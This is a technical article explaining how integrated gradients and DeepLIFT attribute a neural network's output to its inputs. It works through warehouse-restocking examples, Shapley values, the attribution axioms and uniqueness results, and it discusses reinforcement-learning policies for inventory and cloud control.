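# Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT tested against known answers in decision models

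## What is being scored, and what counts as a known answer

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, both from 2017, divide a neural network's output among its inputs, giving each input a score for its share. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another using thousands or millions of fitted weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a particular input gave a particular output. Researchers also apply the two methods to networks that make decisions, such as how much stock to order or how many servers to rent, and use the scores to explain those decisions. The correct scores are usually unknown, so an explanation can look sensible and still be wrong. In a few settings, an independent answer does exist. Before comparing the scores with it, we need to establish what the scores measure and which question the independent answer addresses.

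### A stock controller and its order

Take a program that restocks a warehouse. Each morning it reads the *state*, which here consists of two numbers, the units in stock and the forecast demand. It then takes an *action*: it orders some number of units. Its *policy* is the rule that leads from state to action, usually a neural network. Every day brings a reward, in this case a negative one, because each unit that customers wanted and could not get costs money, and so does each unit left on the shelf. The *return* from a given day is the total of the rewards from then on,

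$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning trains the network, by trial and error, to take actions with a high expected return.

Controllers like this exist. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe the one that Alibaba runs for every product on its Tmall shopping site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse as of October 2025. It reads far more than two numbers, including lead times, promotions and shipments on their way. But one of the rules that Xie and colleagues build into it is simple:

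$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{total inventory},\ 0)$$

In this simplified example, the network sets the target equal to the forecast. Today the forecast is 100 and the stock is 30, so the controller orders the difference, 70. How much of the 70 is due to the forecast, and how much to the stock?

Attribution requires a reference input to compare today with, called the *baseline*. Here the baseline is a quiet day with a forecast of 50 and a stock of 60, on which the controller orders nothing. Today's order is 70 units larger, and the attribution divides that difference among the inputs.

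The crudest way to score an input is to return it to its baseline, leave the other input alone, and measure how much the order changes. This change is the *removal effect*. Returning the forecast to 50 lowers the order to 20, an effect of 50. Returning the stock to 60 lowers the order to 40, an effect of 30. The two effects add up to 80, ten more than the 70 to be divided between the inputs. The extra ten arises because the stock exceeds the forecast by ten on the quiet day, and the rule sets the order to zero instead of minus ten.

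The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a coalition, avoids the overcount. Switch the inputs one at a time from baseline to today's value, credit each with the change it makes, and average over all the orders in which one could do the switching. If the forecast goes first, it lifts the order from 0 to 40, and the stock then adds 30. If the stock goes first, it adds 20 and the forecast adds 50. So the forecast gets 45 and the stock 25. For *n* inputs,

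$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\left[v(P_i^O \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^O)\right]$$

where *O* runs over all the orders, $P_i^O$ is the set of inputs that come before input *i*, and *v* of a set is the output with the inputs in that set at their actual values and the rest at baseline. These shares add up to 70. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have the same property, *completeness*, though they reach their shares by other rules.

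A different baseline gives different shares. If we compare today with a day that had the same forecast but 60 in stock, the forecast gets no share because it has not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a smaller example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a model that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients gives each input one half when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives everything to the second input when the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct because they measure changes from different baselines.

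An attribution score thus describes the network's function between two points, not the world. A score of 45 for the forecast does not mean that a real rise in demand would have caused 45 extra orders, since real demand would also have run down the stock. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods yield causal effects only under assumptions that their users rarely state.

### Naming the output

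The order quantity was an easy thing to score because it is a single number. Many policies choose from a list instead, say 0, 50 or 100 units. The network then produces one raw number for each option, its *logit* $z_a$, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. An input that raises all three logits by 2 therefore scores 2 if the *target output*, the quantity being explained, is the logit of "order 50", and 0 if it is the probability of "order 50". A score is hard to interpret unless the target is reported with it.

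The chosen action is a poor target for a gradient method because it jumps from one option to the next and is flat in between. In practice people score a number associated with the action instead. Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, apply integrated gradients to agents that rent and release virtual machines. For one agent they explain the highest Q-value (the network's estimate of the return from taking a given action), and for another the action that the agent drew from its probabilities. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, study a controller for industrial air compressors and explain the sum of all its outputs. With that target, an input that shifts load from one compressor to another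 without changing the total scores zero, even if it strongly affects both compressors.

Estimated value is the most misleading target because it sounds like performance, but its scores explain the agent's prediction, not its play. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows this on a small grid where the best move is north from every square. Hiding the agent's vertical position changes neither its move nor its return. Yet Shapley values for the estimated value of going north give that position −0.5 in the first square, because the prediction averages 8.5 over the grid but is 8 in that row. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the estimated value is zero everywhere and every score is zero, even for the two enemy marks that force a block.

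### Three questions

"Which inputs matter?" can mean at least three things here:

- What does the network's output depend on?
- What does the task require?
- What does the return depend on?

For the stock controller, each can have a different answer. Suppose it has a third input, last week's sales, which nearly always moved with the forecast in training, and the network learned to use sales and ignore the forecast. A good controller still needs the forecast, because it already includes whatever last week's sales reveal about demand. Today both inputs are 100, the stock is 30, and the network orders 70 units, as before. The baseline for sales is 50. The supplier ships only in cases of 36 and rounds up, so an order for 70 units means two cases.

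Now hide one input at a time by feeding the network its baseline value, while the shelf itself still holds 30.

| Input | Does the order depend on it? | Does the task require it? | Does today's return depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Yes, the order falls to 40 | Yes | No, 40 units is still two cases |
| Forecast | No | Yes | No |
| Last week's sales | Yes, the order falls to 20 | No | Yes, 20 units is one case |

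With two cases, the warehouse has 102 units to meet a demand of 100. With one case, it has 66 units and turns away 34 customers. No two columns of the table agree, so a method that matched one exactly would score badly against the other two.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) precisely separate an input's effect on the action from its effect on the return. To measure the effect on the return, they hide the input in one state and run the original policy everywhere else. Their example is a driverless car that follows the arrow on a road sign and turns at random if it cannot see the arrow. At the first junction, the arrow scores 0.5 for the probability of turning right but 0 for the return, because both roads are equally long and the car collects 8 either way. At the next junction, a wrong turn leads off the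 map. The return there is 9 with the arrow and 4 on average without it, so the arrow scores the full difference of 5. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same construction for the return.

When inputs are correlated, what the network uses can be confused with what the task involves, depending on how a method hides inputs. If it replaces the hidden inputs with values drawn without regard to the remaining ones, the forecast in the warehouse example scores zero, since the network never reads it. If it uses values that are likely given the remaining inputs, the forecast gets credit, because sales can be guessed from it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends both approaches, for different purposes. Applicants who want to know why a model decided as it did need the first, which stays true to the model. In a search for causes in biological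 data, the second found more of the true features when the model was sparse, meaning it used only a few of its inputs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, in their basic form, take one baseline and work through the network's own computation, so their scores are candidate answers to the question of what the network uses. Treating them as answers to the other two questions requires an extra argument.

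People often skip that argument. These scores are regularly used on agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 90 works that explain single actions. Thirteen of these use SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, and five of those use DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT-style scores over many baselines. Yet only 55 of 238 papers on explaining such agents compare their explanations with those of another method.

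One of the cloud agents described above released a large machine while processor load was high, jobs were waiting and few machines were running. Integrated gradients attributed the decision mainly to the two processor-load inputs, and Małota and colleagues judged the decision wrong. The network may have learned the effect of load backwards, or it may have been reacting to something else and the scores were wrong. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

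For the compressors, Bezold and colleagues found that SHAP and plain gradients mostly ranked the inputs alike, with pressure first and the nearest demand forecast usually second. In one set-up, SHAP ranked a compressor's current load above that forecast, but the gradients did not. They take the agreement as robust evidence about the policy, but two methods applied to the same network can make the same error. They also scored an agent after only five rounds of training, found that a compressor's load ranked first, and concluded that explanations are informative only once the policy is reasonably good. This confuses whether the policy is good with whether the score describes the network correctly. A half-trained network may really depend on the compressor's load, in which case the score is correct, because it is only meant to describe the network.

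### Where a known answer can come from

Four sources recur in the literature.

An experimenter who writes down the function, or sets the network's weights by hand, knows which inputs the network uses and how. This makes it certain which inputs should get zero credit, but how to divide credit between inputs that interact is still partly a matter of convention, as the 70 units showed.

Mathematicians have solved some tasks, including certain games, auctions and inventory problems. A solution shows what the task requires, but it describes the network only as far as the network has learned it, which has to be checked separately. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) did this for several classic inventory problems, including perishable goods and dual sourcing, and reports that the trained networks reproduced the known structure of the best policies. If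 an attribution score then contradicts that structure, the network's failure to learn it is no longer the obvious explanation.

An experimenter can also change an input while the agent is running. The agent's recorded action then shows whether the network uses that input, and the rewards summed to the end of the episode show whether the return depends on it. However, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the network's reaction may reveal little about its behavior under ordinary conditions.

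The last source is the dual values of an optimization problem. If the warehouse has limited space, the dual value of that limit, also called its *shadow price*, is how much the best attainable result improves per extra unit of space. Dual values show what the return depends on under the best possible decision, which may not be the one the network makes.

### Measures of agreement

With a known answer in hand, one needs a way to say how close a set of scores comes to it. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, compares two complete orderings of the inputs. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input *i*, then without ties

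$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. *Top-k overlap* is the fraction of the *k* highest-ranked inputs that the two lists share, and *top-1 match* is simply whether the first place agrees. *Sign agreement* asks whether an input pushes the output the same way in both lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) counts it only among the top *k*; one can also count it over all inputs.

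These measures can part company. Here is an invented case with four inputs, ranked by absolute size:

| Input | Known share | Method's score | Known rank | Method's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 40 | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast | 20 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Last week's sales | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Lead time | 2 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The top input matches, and its score is almost exact. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2, the lowest possible value for four inputs when the top one matches. The top-2 overlap is one half, and three of the four signs are right. Both columns of shares add up to 70, so a completeness check would not detect the errors.

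Rank correlations well below 1 are common even between methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a median below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks, according to Sarpong and Commey. A top-1 match is weak evidence when there are few inputs. With four inputs, a random ordering puts the correct one first a quarter of the time.

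## How integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compute their scores

A gradient measures how fast a network's output changes when one input changes slightly. Training software computes the gradients for all inputs in a single backward pass through the network, called *backpropagation*, so they take less computation than almost any other score. In a linear model, the gradient is the input's coefficient, but in a neural network it can be zero even for an input that matters a great deal. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are two ways to avoid this problem.

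### Where the gradient is zero

Suppose the warehouse controller restocks two shops that need $x_1$ and $x_2$ pallets, and the truck holds ten. The order is

$$a = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 10)$$

Today the shops need 8 and 6 pallets, and the controller orders 10. The baseline is a day when the shops need none. The controller would still order 10 today if either shop needed one pallet more or less, so the gradient is (0, 0). The output is flat around today's input, which is called *saturation*. But the controller would order nothing on the baseline day, so the two needs together must account for all 10 pallets.

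Removal effects do a little better. Without the first shop's need the order falls to 6, and without the second's it falls to 8, so the effects are (4, 2), four pallets short of the total. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the paper that presents DeepLIFT, gives a case where removal fails completely. A small network outputs 1 when its two inputs add up to 1 or more. If both inputs are 1, removing either changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero. Shapley values do account for all ten pallets. The first shop adds 8 if it goes first and 4 if it goes second, and the second shop adds 6 if it goes first and 2 if it goes second, so the averages are (6, 4).

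Saturation is common in large networks too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black while an image classifier scored them. The top label's score flattened out for every photograph, and for most it did so by a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph of a camera, the pixels with the highest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blanking out those regions slightly raised the classifier's score for "reflex camera", from 0.994 to 0.997, so the classifier did not need the high-gradient pixels there.

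Gradients can also jump when the output barely changes. Most networks are built from *ReLU* units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The output of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) rises gradually from zero as x passes 10, but its gradient switches from 0 to 1 at that point. The common score "gradient times input" therefore jumps from 0 to just over 10.

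### Integrated gradients

Instead of taking the gradient only at today's input, one can take it everywhere on the way there from the baseline. That is the proposal of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Write *F* for the target output, *x* for the input and *x′* for the baseline. Then the score of input *i* is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

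To score input *i*, integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values, averages the model's gradient with respect to input *i* along that line, and multiplies the average by the change in input *i*.

For the truck, the total need at fraction α of the path is 14α, which reaches ten at α = 5/7. Each extra pallet of need adds a pallet to the order until that point and adds nothing afterwards. The average gradient is therefore 5/7 for both inputs, and the scores are 8 × 5/7 = 5.71 and 6 × 5/7 = 4.29.

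They add up to ten, and the reason is general. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at fraction α of the journey. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. This equality is called completeness.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points:

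$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding steps if the two do not match. With five steps, the truck's scores are (4.8, 3.6), which add up to 8.4, so the check fails. Twenty steps give a total of 9.8, and 300 give 9.99. The check covers only the total, so errors that cancel each other would pass.

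The derivation of completeness needs the gradient to exist along the line, but a ReLU has a kink at zero, where its gradient doesn't exist. The 2017 paper assumes only that the output is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase satisfies it and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. They prove completeness for functions whose rate of change is bounded, as long as the line does not run along a kink. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever its inputs are equal, so it has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the formula is undefined. Kinks are harmless outside such cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients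 Attribution Method*, prove that if one replaces every ReLU with a smooth curve and makes the curves ever sharper, the scores converge to those of the original network.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT looks only at the two ends of the journey. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records for every neuron *t* the *difference from reference*, $\Delta t = t - t^0$, where $t^0$ is the neuron's value on the baseline. It then divides the output's difference among the neurons one layer down, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Each division has to be complete,

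$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

where $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ is the part of Δt that goes to $x_i$. To get from layer to layer, DeepLIFT uses *multipliers*, which are contributions per unit of change:

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the baseline instead of an infinitesimal step. Shrikumar and colleagues pass multipliers backward through a layer of neurons $y_j$ with a chain rule of the usual form:

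$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over $i$ shows that this preserves completeness. For each neuron $y_j$, the contributions of the inputs add up to $\Delta y_j$, and the contributions of the $y_j$ add up to $\Delta z$.

It remains to choose multipliers for the individual steps. Where a neuron takes a weighted sum, $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the *Linear rule* gives each input $w_i \Delta x_i$, so the multiplier is the weight. The constant *b* is the same in both runs and gets nothing. Where a neuron applies a curve or a kink to a single number, $y = f(x)$, the *Rescale rule* uses the ratio of the two differences:

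$$m_{x \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

When Δx is close to zero, the ordinary gradient takes the place of the ratio to avoid dividing by almost nothing.

A network can compute the truck's order as 10 − ReLU(10 − x₁ − x₂). Between the baseline and today, the ReLU's input falls by 14, from 10 to −4, and its output falls by 10, from 10 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier of 10/14. The minus signs before and after the ReLU cancel, so the scores are 8 × 10/14 and 6 × 10/14, or (5.71, 4.29) again. DeepLIFT needs one backward sweep to compute them, while integrated gradients needs one for every step.

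#### RevealCancel

Rescale treats the number entering a neuron as a single change, even if a large push up and a large push down produced it. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the trouble with the smaller of two inputs, which a network can compute as

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its DeepLIFT multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so its score is 0. The second input's score is 1, the entire output. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, (0, 1), because the second input is the smaller one everywhere on the line between the baseline and (3, 1).

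Their second rule, *RevealCancel*, keeps the upward changes $\Delta x^+$ and the downward changes $\Delta x^-$ apart, and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which one could add them:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big]$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big]$$

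Each group has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$. In the example, the upward change $\Delta x^+$ is 3 and the downward change $\Delta x^-$ is −1. The formulas give $\Delta y^+ = 2.5$ and $\Delta y^- = -0.5$, and the final scores are (0.5, 0.5), which are also the Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues call (0, 1) misleading because the minimum depends on both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Both answers are complete, but they differ on whether an input that could have been larger or smaller without affecting the result deserves credit for not limiting it.

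RevealCancel does not, in general, compute Shapley values. The truck's two needs push in the same direction, so the rule puts them in one group and divides the group's effect in proportion to size. This gives (5.71, 4.29), the same as Rescale, whereas the Shapley values are (6, 4). RevealCancel can also give credit for noise. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) outputs zero both at (3, 3) and at the baseline. Rescale gives both inputs zero, but RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues combine the rules in one of their DNA models, with Rescale in the lower layers and RevealCancel in the higher ones.

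#### Scoring a choice between actions

A policy that converts logits into probabilities adds another place where the output can saturate. Shrikumar and colleagues consider an output that maps the sum of two inputs to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the baseline. When the inputs are 50 and 0, the output is almost 1 and the first input scores 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each input scores only 0.25 even though both are larger than before. To avoid this, they compute scores for the logit instead of the probability.

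The drawback, as with the stock controller, is that an input can score on a logit without affecting the choice. Their correction is to subtract an input's average contribution over all *n* options:

$$C'_{\Delta x \Delta z_a} = C_{\Delta x \Delta z_a} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} C_{\Delta x \Delta z_b}$$

The input that raised all three of the stock controller's logits by 2 now scores 2 − 2 = 0.

#### DeepSHAP

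Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed *DeepSHAP*, the average of DeepLIFT-style scores over many baselines, in 2017. With *K* baselines, usually samples from the data, the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_i\big(x, x'^{(k)}\big)$$

Suppose the truck's second baseline is a day when the shops need 4 and 2 pallets and the controller orders 6. Rescale gives scores of (2, 2) against that day. The average of (5.71, 4.29) and (2, 2) is (3.86, 3.14). These averaged scores add up to 7, which is today's order minus the average order on the two baseline days.

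Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. The truck is such a network, but with the baseline (0, 0) DeepSHAP gives 5.71, while the Shapley value is 6. So a gap between DeepSHAP and the true Shapley value can remain however many baselines one uses.

### The axioms

Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are all complete, and yet they do not give the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice by listing properties that any good method should have. They call them axioms. In the more exact wording of Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, with $A_i(x, x', F)$ as the score of input *i*, they are:

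- *Sensitivity(a)*: if *x* and *x′* differ in input *i* only, and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i \neq 0$.
- *Sensitivity(b)*, or *dummy*: if *F* does not vary with input *i* anywhere, then $A_i = 0$.
- *Implementation invariance*: the scores depend only on the function from inputs to output, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- *Completeness*: $\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$.
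- *Linearity*: the scores of $\alpha F + \beta G$ are α times the scores of *F* plus β times the scores of *G*.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping inputs *i* and *j* never changes *F*, and the two have equal values and equal baselines, then $A_i = A_j$.

The 2017 paper treats sensitivity(a) as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this implication does not hold for every method, since a complete method could give the credit to an input that never changed. The implication does hold for integrated gradients, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, and for DeepLIFT, because a contribution is a multiplier times $\Delta x_i$.

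#### Two networks that compute one function

DeepLIFT's weak point is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate it with two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. The expressions inside their outer brackets differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

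Integrated gradients gives the same scores however the function is wired. The output is zero along the first half of the line and has gradient (1, −1) along the second half, so the scores are (1.5, −0.5).

With Rescale, the inner ReLUs in *f* pass their inputs through unchanged, so their multipliers are 1. The outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The scores are (1.5, −0.5). In *g*, the first inner ReLU's input changes by 3 and its output changes by 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The scores are (3 × 2/3, −1) = (2, −1).

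The threshold of 1 explains the gap. In *f* it sits in the outer unit, where it reduces the scores of both inputs. In *g* it applies only to the first input, so the second gets its full −1. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which they say fails when finite differences replace gradients. But their formula has a single intermediate neuron, and in that case the differences cancel and the chain rule holds exactly. The scores depend on the wiring only when several inputs meet in a later nonlinear neuron.

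Subtracting one network from the other gives a network, *f* − *g*, that outputs zero for every input, so neither x₁ nor x₂ has any influence. Rescale still gives them scores of −0.5 and 0.5. These scores satisfy completeness because they add up to zero, but they break sensitivity(b). Measuring x₁ in units of three makes both inputs equal 1. Rescale then breaks symmetry as well, because swapping the inputs never changes the output but their scores still differ.

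RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both *f* and *g*, but in other cases its scores depend on how the network is wired. In the network for the smaller of two inputs, adding a neuron that only copies x₁ − x₂ before the ReLU changes the scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). This happens because the copy passes the ReLU a single upward change of 2 instead of separate positive and negative changes.

| Axiom | Gradient | Removal effect | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley values |
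|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity(b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Completeness | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three "No" entries for DeepLIFT concern functions. DeepLIFT still gives zero to an input with no connection to the output, and linearity holds when two networks run side by side and their outputs are added.

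Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network with spare capacity can represent one function with many sets of weights, and that chance may decide which set training finds. Because DeepLIFT's scores can depend on the weights as well as the function, two restocking controllers that place identical orders in every situation could get different explanations. If DeepLIFT recovers the right scores on a hand-built network, the result holds for that wiring, but a trained network that computes the same function may be wired differently.

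### Do the axioms single out one method?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy every property in the table. The 2017 paper nevertheless claims that integrated gradients is unique in a certain sense, and the truck example shows why this matters.

A *path method* works like integrated gradients but may follow any route from the baseline to the input. Every route from (0, 0) to (8, 6) on which the needs only grow crosses the line where they add up to ten. Before the crossing, each extra pallet of need adds one to the order, and after it, extra need adds nothing. The scores are therefore the coordinates of the crossing point. The straight line crosses at (5.71, 4.29). The route that raises the first need fully before the second crosses at (8, 2), and the route that raises the second need first crosses at (4, 6). The average of those two points is the Shapley result, (6, 4).

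The uniqueness claim has two steps. First, path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. Second, integrated gradients is the only path method that respects symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, also satisfies all the axioms. They object to the amount of computation it requires and to having to run the network on strange mixtures of baseline and input.

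#### The first step

For the first step, the 2017 paper relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem does not carry over to networks. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, which makes possible some methods that Friedman's setting excludes.

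One example is a path that doubles back, applied to the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The path raises x₂, raises x₁, lowers x₂, lowers x₁, then raises x₂ and then x₁ again. The score for x₁ increases by 1 each time x₁ rises, because x₂ is 1 both times, and the score for x₂ decreases by 1 when x₂ falls. The final scores of (2, −1) are complete, and the method satisfies the other three axioms too, yet it gives a negative score to an input that can only increase the product. Averages over paths that never turn back cannot produce such a score, so the claim as Lundstrom and colleagues interpret it is false. The same error undermines two later uniqueness claims from 2020.

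They fix this by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as the inputs move from their baselines toward their actual values. They then prove that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages over paths that never turn back. For the truck, the first shop's score can then be anywhere between 4 and 8.

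#### The second step

The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have the same value and the same baseline. The shops need 8 and 6 pallets, so it does not apply to them, even though both needs count equally for the truck. Lerma and Lucas use this gap to build a counterexample, a rule that follows the straight line whenever the axiom applies and a curve otherwise. They admit the rule is artificial and see no reason to use it, but it satisfies the axiom as the 2017 paper words it.

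Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with *affine scale invariance*, which requires that the scores stay the same when an input's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Any problem in which every input differs from its baseline can then be rescaled so that all baselines are 0 and all inputs are 1. Symmetry applies to these equal values and requires the path to be straight. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method that meets both requirements among those that use a single path without turning back. Shapley values also meet both requirements and are excluded only by the restriction to a single path.

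Their other three results need no such restriction. Each adds an axiom that separates integrated gradients from Shapley values on the merits.

*Proportionality* requires that scores be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The truck's order is such an output, so inputs of 8 and 6 get scores of 5.71 and 4.29. Only integrated gradients satisfies this axiom together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors who put money into a common pot than for the inputs of a model.

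*Symmetric monotonicity* compares scores per unit of change. If the output never rises faster with one input than with another, the first input must not score higher per unit. An extra pallet of need has the same effect on the order whichever shop it comes from, so both shops must score the same per pallet. Integrated gradients gives each shop 0.71. The Shapley values are 0.75 for the first shop and 0.67 for the second, which violates the axiom. When the output is smooth, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetric monotonicity together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b). Adding non-decreasing positivity extends this result to ReLU networks.

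The last characterization starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$, with both inputs measured from their baselines. At (2, 2), Shapley values split the result equally, while integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of it because each input's share is proportional to its exponent. Integrated gradients is the only method that splits every such product this way and whose scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for the function's polynomial approximations.

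So the original six axioms are not enough to choose between (5.71, 4.29) and (6, 4). Adding proportionality or symmetric monotonicity would be enough, but someone who finds an equal split of an interaction fairer has no reason to accept either property. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and expect that other reasonable properties would rule out integrated gradients in other settings.

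### When the two methods agree

Integrated gradients and Rescale gave the same scores for the truck and for the network *f*, but different ones for *g*. In a network with one layer of nonlinear units and a linear output,

$$F = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma(h_j), \qquad h_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$$

they always agree. Here σ is the nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, and $h_j$ is the number that enters unit *j*. As the inputs move along the straight line, each $h_j$ moves at a constant speed. The average slope of σ over the journey is therefore $\Delta\sigma_j / \Delta h_j$, which is the Rescale multiplier. The truck's network has this form.

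When a model has a second nonlinear layer, the values entering that layer no longer change at a constant rate along the path. In *g*, the value entering the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −1/3 a third of the way along, returns to 0 halfway, and ends at 1. The ReLU is therefore off for the first half of the path, which integrated gradients takes into account. Rescale compares only the start and end values, 0 and 1, so it treats the ReLU as fully on.

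Sarpong and Commey give general conditions for agreement, which they credit to Ancona and co-authors. The network may contain only linear layers and units that apply a steadily rising function to one number at a time, such as ReLU or sigmoid, and the baseline must be single and fixed. The two methods then coincide in the limit of small changes in the input. With ReLUs, if the input is so close to the baseline that no unit switches on or off between them, every multiplier equals a slope, and both methods reduce to the gradient times the change. The limit is necessary because *g* meets all the other conditions and its scores still differ at (3, 1). Many baselines, such as an input of all zeros, are far from the input they are compared with.

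Ancona and co-authors also found in experiments that the two methods' scores were highly correlated. This early result is about the networks they tested and may not hold for a current policy, so it needs to be checked there.

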